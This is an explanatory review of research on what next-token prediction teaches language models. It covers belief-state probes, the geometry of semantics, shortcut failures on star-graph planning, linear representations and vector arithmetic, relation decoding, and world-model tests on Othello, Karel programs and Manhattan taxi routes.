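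Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes fitted to 1,000 later positions recovered the belief states at 4,000 others, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and model. In three of the four families of processes, belief states contain information beyond the next-token probabilities, and the probes found such extra information in the models. In the fourth, Mess3, belief states and next-token probabilities are equivalent, and the probes found no extra information.

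Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the part of the activations that the probe reads. The model's predictions became much worse when they wrote an unrelated belief state into that part, but stayed about as good when the intervention preserved the right information. This is evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads, which the 2024 experiments did not show.

The models still predicted less accurately than an ideal predictor would. For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as is possible from only the last three to five letters, and the smallest Gemma model sometimes did no better than a predictor that sees only the last letter. The models' activations usually held enough information for better predictions than the models made. The results show that training on ordinary text can produce a general ability to infer a process's hidden state, but they don't show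 how often a language model does this for an unfamiliar process, because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well.

### Which words can follow which contexts

Nobody can write down the correct belief states for natural language, but one can still ask how the words in a training text should shape a model's representations. Word2vec has been analyzed as factorizing a table of counts, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend this idea to next-token prediction in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, where a context is all the text before the word. Each entry records only whether the word ever follows that context in the training text, not how often. From each entry they subtract the share of the vocabulary that follows the context, so every column sums to zero.

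Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of four words and contexts of the form "The organism that moves around is the".

| | moves around | makes food from sunlight | has fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| shark | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| tulip | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| oak | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, as it does for a table of word pairs. The strongest pattern gives *dog* a score of 0.63, *shark* 0.36, and *tulip* and *oak* −0.49 each, so it separates animals from plants. The second, less than half as strong, separates *dog* (0.60) from *shark* (−0.79) and leaves the plants close to zero. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found the same kind of hierarchy in a larger set of such sentences, where the first pattern separated animals from plants and the second mainly separated mammals from other animals. They also argue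 that a model learns the stronger patterns first.

Unlike a table of word pairs, this table preserves word order, since "the dog bit the" and "the bit dog the" would have separate columns. But the theory treats each context as a unit whose vector can be set freely in training, and leaves out the network that has to compute that vector from the words, so it can't explain how a model handles a context it has never seen. It also assumes that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, whereas Qwen3.5-9B uses 4,096 numbers and modern vocabularies exceed 50,000 tokens. The result describes the end point of very long training, and even there the table is only a proxy for the exact solution. A proof shows that the proxy is accurate in symmetric cases, and experiments support its accuracy in others.

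Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, gives a guarantee that starts from how well a model predicts. He measures how differently two words are used by comparing the probabilities of the contexts in which each appears:

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(c | word 1) × p(c | word 2))

where the sum runs over all contexts c. This squared Hellinger distance is 0 if the two words have identical contexts and 1 if they share none. Wang proves that, under certain conditions, a model with accurate predictions must place words with similar contexts close together and words with different contexts far apart. In a simulation, he trained a small model only to predict tokens from 16 semantic groups, without telling it which token belonged to which group. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the ranking by distance between their vectors correlated with the ranking by difference in contexts at 0.79.

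The guarantee depends heavily on word frequency. The error in H can be as large as √(ε/p), where ε is the model's loss above the lowest possible loss and p is the frequency of the rarer word. If ε is 0.0001 and the rarer word makes up 1% of the text, the error can be up to 0.1. If the rarer word makes up 0.01%, the error can be up to 1, which is the entire range of H, so the theorem puts no limit on the error. Most words in a real vocabulary are rarer than that. Wang also assumes unlimited text, and the theorem covers similarity of context, which isn't always similarity of meaning.

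### When every context occurs only once

Both theories rely on different contexts sharing some of their next words. If "San Francisco is famous for its" and "Los Angeles is famous for its" are both followed by "beaches", their columns in the table overlap. In real training, however, contexts are often thousands of tokens long, and almost all of them occur only once, with one next word. If two such contexts have different next words, their columns don't overlap at all, even if one context ends in "red circle" and the other in "red square".

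Research on image classifiers had already described how training should arrange representations in this situation. If each input has exactly one correct label and the labels are equally common, a large network trained for long enough should map all inputs with the same label to one point and space the points equally. Pictures of cars are then as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs. In a language model, this effect, called neural collapse, would remove all information about meaning from the final representations except which token comes next.

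In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) followed this process in small transformers trained on invented languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs contained an identifying number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct output was a single token naming the colour and shape, such as RED_CIRCLE. With two colours and four shapes, there were eight possible outputs. The loss does not treat RED_CIRCLE as any more closely related to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR.

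At regular points in training, the researchers compared the similarities between the model's final-layer vectors with two predictions. The first was that inputs sharing more attributes would have more similar vectors, and the second was that only inputs with the same output would have similar vectors. Agreement with the first prediction rose early and then declined, while agreement with the second rose later. In the largest model, which had eight layers, the vectors were clearly grouped by colour and shape after 30 passes through the data. After 10,000 passes, they were mostly grouped by exact output. Two invented setups that were more like language gave similar results.

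The early grouping probably arises because inputs for RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE contain the same words for shades of red. Early in training, the network can use these words to narrow down the answer before it can tell all eight outputs apart. Semantic structure would then be a useful stage in reducing the loss, but the lowest loss would not require it in the final layer.

This needn't mean that large language models lose the grouping. The decline took thousands of passes through the same 800 examples, whereas developers usually train a model on most of a large text only a few times. The grouping can also survive in earlier layers after it fades from the last. And the model in the experiment made only one prediction per example, while a model that predicts every token of a long text can use information about red things in many more ways.

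Hidden structure can also have several levels. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) generated sentences from random grammars. In these grammars, a hidden symbol at the root expands into two or three others, which expand again until only tokens remain. They show that an algorithm can recover the hidden symbols by grouping short strings of neighbouring tokens that correlate with the root in the same way, then repeating this one level up. The amount of data real networks needed matched the amount the algorithm requires. But the networks learned to identify the root symbol from labelled examples, and Parley and colleagues only discuss what this might mean for next-token prediction.

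They also mention earlier work, which found that a grammar is practically impossible to learn once its sentences are long if its rules are chosen so that the relevant correlations vanish. A perfect predictor would still have to use the grammar's hidden symbols.

### When training stops at a shortcut

Sutskever's argument and the coin example both concern the best possible predictor. A trained model is finite, and training changes it in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss, so it may never reach the solution the objective rewards most.

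Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argued that next-token training can fail to teach a model the plan for an answer, and they built a task to show this. They set aside a more familiar criticism, that errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, a 200-token answer will contain at least one mistake about 87% of the time. That is a problem with carrying out a plan, and a model could in principle check its work and go back.

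The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead outwards from one start node. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path. For example, if the start is 3, the goal is 9 and the connections are 5→9, 3→7, 7→2 and 3→5, the answer is 3, 5, 9. The path is easy to find by working backwards, since only 5 leads to 9 and only 3 leads to 5.

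As in all next-token training, the model is given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, which is called teacher forcing. Once the model has been given 3 and 5, it can find 9 by looking up where 5 leads. The same lookup works for every later node on a longer path, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Only the first step from the start requires planning, and the model has to learn the whole backward search from that one token. A partly correct search gives a wrong answer there, so improving one part of it doesn't lower the loss.

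The researchers trained several models, including a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (a network without attention), on 200,000 examples each. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, nearly all the models followed that path to its end.

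Reversing the answers, so that the model wrote the path from goal to start, made the task easy to learn. Training the model to predict every node from the graph alone, with the correct answer hidden, also helped on some of the smaller graphs. So the networks could represent a solution, but ordinary next-token training didn't find it. This refutes the assumption that training will always reach good prediction if a simple solution exists. It is consistent with the claim that good prediction requires modelling the source, because these models predicted the first step badly.

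### How general the failure is

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replied that the broader conclusion is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. He confirmed that small transformers fail the original task even with only nine nodes, then found several minor changes that let them learn it with standard teacher forcing. One was to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens at random. If the first two nodes are missing, the model has to work backwards from the goal to find the third, which is a shorter version of the search it needs for the first. Frydenlund concluded that the task is hard because it is so minimal that it contains no easier versions of the problem to learn from. Preventing the cheat isn't necessary if a model can practice the parts in some other way. His solutions became less reliable as the graphs grew, though.

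Changing the training data can have the same effect. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a method that inserts a later piece of the path before the answer as a subgoal. Models trained on this data with ordinary teacher forcing could solve longer graphs after generating their own subgoals.

Other researchers changed the objective. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several upcoming tokens from each position, but had them write their answers one token at a time as usual. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. Analysing a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the extra prediction gives the first layer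 its own training signal to attend to the goal, from which the second layer can work backwards. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports close to 100% accuracy on all the star graphs it tested. The added objective is meant to make a model form belief states directly.

Huang and colleagues also tried a graph that branches at every node, where looking up the next connection is never enough. Next-token training did improve with more data and larger models on this graph, even though it seems harder than the star graph. Each later step is a smaller planning problem of the same kind, so the model gets practice from the training text that it doesn't get with the star graph. On two other tasks, the benefit of predicting more tokens varied widely. In Countdown, where the model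 must find a calculation that reaches a target number, accuracy rose only from 60% with next-token training to 65% with seven tokens. In 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle where each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition holds, it rose from 10% to 87%.

It is unclear how often ordinary text resembles the star graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that novels might, because an author has to plan a character's backstory before writing the conflict it will help to resolve. A model could learn to write a plausible resolution from the preceding pages without ever learning to plan the backstory. As Frydenlund points out, they conjectured this but did not test it. Unlike star graphs, novels also contain many smaller plans, down to single sentences whose beginnings depend on how they will end, and these should help a model learn to plan.

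## Vector arithmetic inside transformers

Fournier and colleagues found that the semantic offsets in GPT-2's input vectors were no more regular than would be expected by chance. The 2013 regularity might still appear in a transformer's later layers, but even if it does, the model might not use it to make predictions. Experiments since 2023 suggest that language models answer some questions about relations with something close to vector arithmetic, and many others in more complicated ways.

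### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalises the king and queen result. It holds that a model represents a concept such as gender or tense as a direction in the space of its activations. Park, Choe and Veitch gave it an exact form in 2023, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has an output vector γ(y) for every token y. The probability of y is proportional to

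exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A direction represents a two-valued concept if moving λ(x) along it makes the concept more probable in what comes next. For example, moving along a direction for "female" should make "queen" more probable relative to "king".

A stricter definition requires the direction to stay the same across contexts, so the offset from *king* to *queen* must be parallel to the offset from *man* to *woman*, though their lengths may differ. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures this with the cosine similarity between the two offsets, and a score of 1 meets the strict definition.

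Scores below 1 are harder to interpret, because a model's predictions depend only on the products λ(x) · γ(y). Multiplying the first entry of every output vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every λ(x) by 10 changes no probability. But it turns the offsets (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) into (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), which raises their cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.995. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the training objective does not determine this geometry. Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under any such stretching, so perfect parallelism is less arbitrary than a score of 0.6. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar theorem, which states that under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*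 (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### How parallel directions form

Yang and colleagues use an example with red and blue squares and circles. A network's vector for each picture contains a part for shape, a part for colour and an interaction part for the particular combination. The interaction pushes the offset from circle to square one way for red pictures and the opposite way for blue ones. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape, the cosine similarity between the two offsets is

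α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The four-word example with *king* and *queen* had the same structure. Without the logarithm, its extra term was 0.6 times as strong as the female attribute, which gives a similarity of only 0.25.

For a simple network with no nonlinear steps, Yang and colleagues solved the whole course of training exactly. The similarity ends up at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the outputs that the network has to produce. If the network has to give shape and colour as separate labels, ν_y is 0 and the offsets become perfectly parallel. If it has to give a single label for each combination, as the token "queen" stands for both royal and female, the formula's assumptions make ν_y equal to 1. With ν_x at 0.5, the similarity is then only 0.17. Next-token prediction resembles the second case more closely, although a real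 text also contains words such as "she" that depend on gender alone, and the theory covers squared error on labelled examples rather than language modelling.

Real networks rarely reach perfect alignment. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the similarity rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. They also prove that the nonlinear step weakens the alignment in the nonlinear networks they analyse, and they report evidence of this in Gemma 4, a Google language model.

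Probes also generalize better when offsets are aligned. Suppose a researcher trains a shape probe on red pictures and tests it on blue ones, and the average blue square and average blue circle lie four standard deviations apart. By Yang and colleagues' approximation, the probe makes about 2% errors if the red and blue circle-to-square offsets are parallel, 16% if their cosine similarity is 0.5, and 50%, the same as guessing, if they are at right angles.

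### Analogies with the activations of Llama-2

An activation holds much more than a word's meaning. For "boat", it may also record that the word is lowercase, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this other information interferes with analogies, and looked for a way to filter it out of Llama-2-7b's activations.

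Feucht and colleagues used the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads copy the literal token, and others, called "concept" heads, copy its meaning. The researchers added up the weights that the 80 strongest concept heads apply to what they copy, and filtered each word's activation by multiplying it by the result. To get an activation for Athens, they gave the model "She travelled to Athens". With the filter, arithmetic such as *Athens* minus *Greece* plus *China* gave the right nearest neighbour 80% of the time, compared with 47% without it. For capitals, the filtered arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after a prompt with five examples.

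A filter built from the "token" heads worked better for spelling changes, such as *coding* minus *code* plus *dance*. Plural nouns worked with both filters, but plural verbs worked only with the token filter, perhaps because they have more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. Feucht and colleagues could keep only 256 of the filters' 4,096 dimensions without losing accuracy.

So the 2013 regularity exists in part of the activations of a model trained on next-token prediction. The test was easier than the original in one way, because the candidates were only the words in each task's own list. But it apparently allowed question words as answers, since many of the errors were words from the question. Some relations can't form a parallelogram. If "opposite" were a fixed offset, the step from *possible* to *impossible* would be the same as the step back, so its length would have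 to be zero.

### Words in roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain additive analogies by how a vector combines words with their positions. They call the word a filler and its position a role, and bind the two by multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. If *doctor* is (1, 2), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), then *doctor* as subject is (1, 0, 2, 0) and *doctor* as object is (0, 1, 0, 2). The vector for a sentence is the sum of its bound pairs, passed through a linear map. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore have different vectors, which they would not if the word vectors were simply added.

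Changing the subject from *doctor* to *lawyer* then adds the difference between the two words, bound to the subject role. The verb and the object cancel, so the offset is the same in every sentence:

(lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject

where ⊗ stands for the binding.

Zhang and McCoy first tested this on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. They made each analogy by applying the same change to the same positions in two sequences, and they kept the sequences in the question as possible answers. The right sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time.

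They then tested sentences such as "the doctor will see the student", made from 77 occupations and five verbs. They used three models designed to produce sentence vectors and three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and ranked each answer against all 29,645 possible sentences. Offsets calculated from fillers and roles did at least as well as offsets between the models' own vectors. In ModernBERT, one of the sentence-vector models, the offsets between its own vectors for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 in the examples shown. The formula accounts for at least 90% of the variation in the sentence vectors, but only 64% to 74% of the variation in the language models' activations.

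The 99.2% figure comes from networks trained on neither text nor next-token prediction. The analogies also require less than the *king* and *queen* analogy, because both pairs swap the same two fillers. Replacing *doctor* with *lawyer* twice requires no direction shared with other words, whereas a gender direction has to carry over from *man* and *woman* to *king* and *queen*. The sentence results do cover order, which pairwise co-occurrence counts leave out.

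### Why an intervention is stronger evidence

An analogy test takes vectors from a model and does the arithmetic outside it. Suppose a network stores a country's identity in two places, but its later layers use only one of them. Analogies could work equally well with the vectors from either place, but the network's answer would change only if we altered the vector its later layers use.

After an intervention, the model itself produces the output. No words are excluded to improve the result, so the model can return any token, including the one it would have returned without the intervention.

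Zhang and McCoy used the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". In a standard intervention, they replaced an activation with the corresponding one from a sentence about a linguist and measured how far this moved the answer towards "linguist". They then repeated the test with replacements constructed from the calculated difference between the two subjects. Across all layers and 14 positions in the prompt, the constructed replacements had almost the same effects as the real ones, with an average difference below 0.002 on the paper's score in all three language models. Many positions probably had little effect under either method, which makes close agreement easier, but the constructed replacements also reproduced the large effects in the same places. This is good evidence that these models use the difference, at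 least in sentences of this fixed form.

### Adding a vector for "capital of"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, had earlier looked for vector additions that a model performs on its own. Each transformer layer contains a feedforward network, which calculates a vector and adds it to the current activation. They converted the activation into word probabilities after every layer to follow the answer as it formed. When the 24-layer GPT2-Medium had to name the capital of Poland, the most probable word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

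Merullo and colleagues took the vector that the feedforward network added at this point and inserted it into an unrelated text, the repeated phrase "table mug free China". Normally the model continues the pattern with "China". When the vector replaced the feedforward outputs in layers 18 to 23, the model produced "Beijing". If adding the same vector turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing", the two offsets must be at least roughly similar, as in the 2013 equation.

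They repeated this for three tasks, each with a vector taken from a single example. The last column gives the share of cases where the intervention had no real effect.

| Task | Example | Right answer became the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | *China*, *Beijing* | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capital letters | *brown*, *Brown* | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | *abolish*, *abolished* | 7.8% | 19% |

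The success rates were modest, but the right answer usually moved up the ranking. For world capitals, it rose from about tenth place to third. When the intervention failed, the model typically still answered with the country, much as word2vec returns *king* when input words are allowed as answers. An objection to the word-vector evidence also applies here. The addition may only move the activation towards capitals in general, with Beijing chosen because its representation is close to China's.

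The vectors worked less well in GPT-J, a larger model, where only capital letters gave strong results. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, not for relations such as country and language, where several countries share a language.

Models seem to need this step to recall information, but not to copy it from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feedforward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a task about coloured objects fell by 73% when it had to capitalise the answer itself, but by only 17% when the prompt already contained the answer in the right form.

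### Relations as linear maps

Adding a vector moves every subject by the same amount. A linear map can also rotate and stretch, so the step may differ from one subject to another. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether such a map could stand in for most of a model's layers. They write it as

o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the activation at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". W is a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which records how much each number in o changes when one slightly changes a number in s. They averaged it over eight examples of a relation, calculated b from the same examples, and used β to correct the size of the effect. The 2013 offset is the special case in which βW leaves s unchanged.

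They tested the map on 47 relations in GPT-J, counting only facts the model already answered correctly. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. Adding a constant vector did worse than the map for every type of relation. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J answered correctly for 69 companies.

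Hernandez and colleagues then inverted the map to calculate what change to the model's activation for "Miles Davis" should make it answer "guitar". For selected relations, such edits worked about as well as replacing the activation with that of a guitarist, Cat Stevens. In almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answers for unedited subjects. A successful edit therefore shows that the direction affects the answer, but the model may normally compute the relation in a way the map doesn't capture. Agreement on unedited subjects measures how much of that normal computation the map describes.

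In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B, where the map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father. They could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They gave the model a subject followed by "is known for", used derivatives to estimate which words it was ready to output, and checked how highly the answer to the relation ranked among them. Across 28 relations, the answer's typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with the map's success. For example, a country's activation may already make its capital prominent, but few people are known for who their father is.

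Rohweder and colleagues cite 2025 work in which linear maps were more accurate when subjects and answers often occurred together in the training text. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look because only the first token of the answer counts. When the task was to name a person's university, the model's answer was just "University" in 54 of 91 cases.

### Unused information and features without a direction

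A model's activations can encode a fact that its output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then had it complete the same sentence. The model gave the true answer in only 2% of 11,891 such tests. Applying the relation's linear map to the activation at the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. In many cases, the model had evidently retrieved the true answer but then copied the false one from the prompt. A probe could therefore correctly read "London" from the activation even though the model will output "Oslo".

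A network can also use information that a linear probe, which relies on weighted sums of the network's activations, cannot fully extract. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments, one type of recurrent network reversed every test sequence perfectly. The network needed the first number in the sequence to produce the last item of its answer, but a linear probe trained to read that number from its final hidden state was right only 58.7% of the time.

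Both results limit the linear representation hypothesis. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the usual form of this hypothesis, in which each concept has a one-dimensional direction. The months are another exception, because they form a circle, which needs two dimensions. Zhang and McCoy argue that their bindings, which are still linear but occupy several dimensions, allow for features that a single direction misses.

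### One representation with several uses

The capital vector produces one kind of answer, but a representation of France should support answers about its capital, currency and continent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) looks for such flexible representations in Claude. Its method resembles the one Hernandez and colleagues used to build their maps, but it averages the derivatives over a large, varied collection of text instead of over examples of one relation. The method is meant to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

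Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that the method picks out. It reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall any of the three facts, and that patterns in the J-space causally affect Claude's performance on such tasks. Because several computations use the "France" pattern, it is closer to a representation of a country than a vector that only turns countries into capitals.

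When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Claude does not normally use the J-space to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts. If GPT-2 works the same way, the vector additions that turn Poland into Warsaw happen mostly outside the J-space.

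## Tests for a learned model of the world: Othello, taxi routes and orbits

Researchers can check whether a network represents the complete state of a board game, because the rules and the moves so far determine what is on every square, and a short program can calculate it. With a subject like France, they can only check the facts they think of, because nobody can list everything a language model ought to represent about it. If a network learns to predict moves from lists of moves alone, the board is a latent variable that never appears in the training text, and researchers can compare the true board with whatever the network represents. They can do the same with a car's location on a known street map, or with planets that obey a known law.

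### Reading and editing an Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the game of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so whether a move is legal may depend on most of the moves before it.

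Their network, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training text contains no rules, no boards and no statement that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

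To check that the network had not memorised the games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the network again. The retrained network predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences it could not have seen. It may still have seen some of the board positions, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

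The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. A small nonlinear network used as a probe misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer, but about 26% on the untrained network. The untrained network's activations also carry information about the moves, so the nonlinear probe couldn't work out the board from just any encoding of them.

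To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one square, for example from white to black. In each of the last five layers, they adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the probe reported the altered board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If ten moves were legal, they took the network's ten most probable moves. Each wrong move counted as two errors, because it also meant that a legal move was missing from the list.

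Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for boards like these, so this is strong evidence that it calculates them from the board it represents.

The researchers also edited each square in turn to see which squares a prediction depended on. In the version trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the version trained on championship games, which makes sense because those players were trying to win.

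### A linear code for the board

The representation was simpler than it had seemed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% they got with a nonlinear probe for colour.

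A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and on whose turn it is. A weighted sum that is high for the current player's discs is high for black discs on Black's turns and for white discs on White's turns, so over a whole game it does not distinguish black from white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong form.

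When a model represents the board linearly, researchers can edit that representation by adding a vector, much as in the 2013 word analogies. Nanda and colleagues changed an opponent's disc to the player's own by adding the direction for "mine" at that square to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

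These edits are a more demanding test than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment because the researchers predicted exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. Their predictions were nearly always right.

### Separating the model from the probe

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one does not rule out the possibility that the trained network only stores an orderly list of its inputs. A probe could learn to interpret such a list even if it could not interpret an untrained network's activations. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

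The training texts used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. Each of the 500,000 texts showed five starting grids, the five grids that a program turned them into, and then the program itself, but none of the grids in between. After training only on next-token prediction, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

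As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard used probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. If the activations held only a list of instructions and the probe itself computed their effects, the probe should learn different meanings for the same instructions just as easily. They therefore trained new probes on the same activations after changing what the instructions meant. One version swapped left and right. The other changed all five instructions, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. The table gives a combined accuracy for the three properties.

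| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, which suggests that the activations hold some of the results of running the program. But the two-layer probe reached 76.1% with meanings that the language model had never encountered, so much of its 82.3% accuracy with the original meanings could come from the probe's own computation. Part of the drop in the last column may also occur because the changed meanings make the program harder to follow. Picking up or putting down a marker normally affects none of the three properties, but under the changed meanings both instructions turn the robot. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but it lowered accuracy by only 1.7 to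 5.9 points.

Jin and Rinard also report, on thinner evidence, that the activations predict states the robot has not yet reached. For the state two instructions ahead, the two-layer probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a program that is given the robot's current state and returns it as the prediction. For one instruction ahead, the probe did worse than this program, at 79.2% against 83.9%. They didn't edit the activations, so they didn't test whether the model uses the information the probes extract.

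### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can nearly always make valid predictions without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and may use any column that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

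They looked for this weakness in models of Manhattan's streets. They generated directions such as "north, east, north" between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. There were three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to mimic varying traffic, and random routes.

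The models did well on the usual tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then added two tests that check predictions beyond the next turn.

Their compression test compares two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Since the car is in the same place, the same turns must be possible from then on. The researchers sampled 30 continuations in which the model gave every turn a probability above 1% after one route, then checked whether every turn was also above 1% after the other. If any continuation fails this check, the pair scores zero.

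The distinction test compares routes that lead to different states by finding the shortest sequences of turns that are possible from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

For the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another valid one at random and let it continue.

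| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, varied traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
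| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The compression test is so strict that a score of 0.50 could come from a model that is almost always right about individual turns. If the continuations average 50 turns, each comparison involves about 1,500 turns. A model that wrongly rejects one turn in 2,000, at random, would fail 53% of the comparisons.

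The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes that long would have none, which is close to the 69% that stayed valid. A single detour therefore seems to have ruined most of the routes it affected, even though a driver with a map would have found another way.

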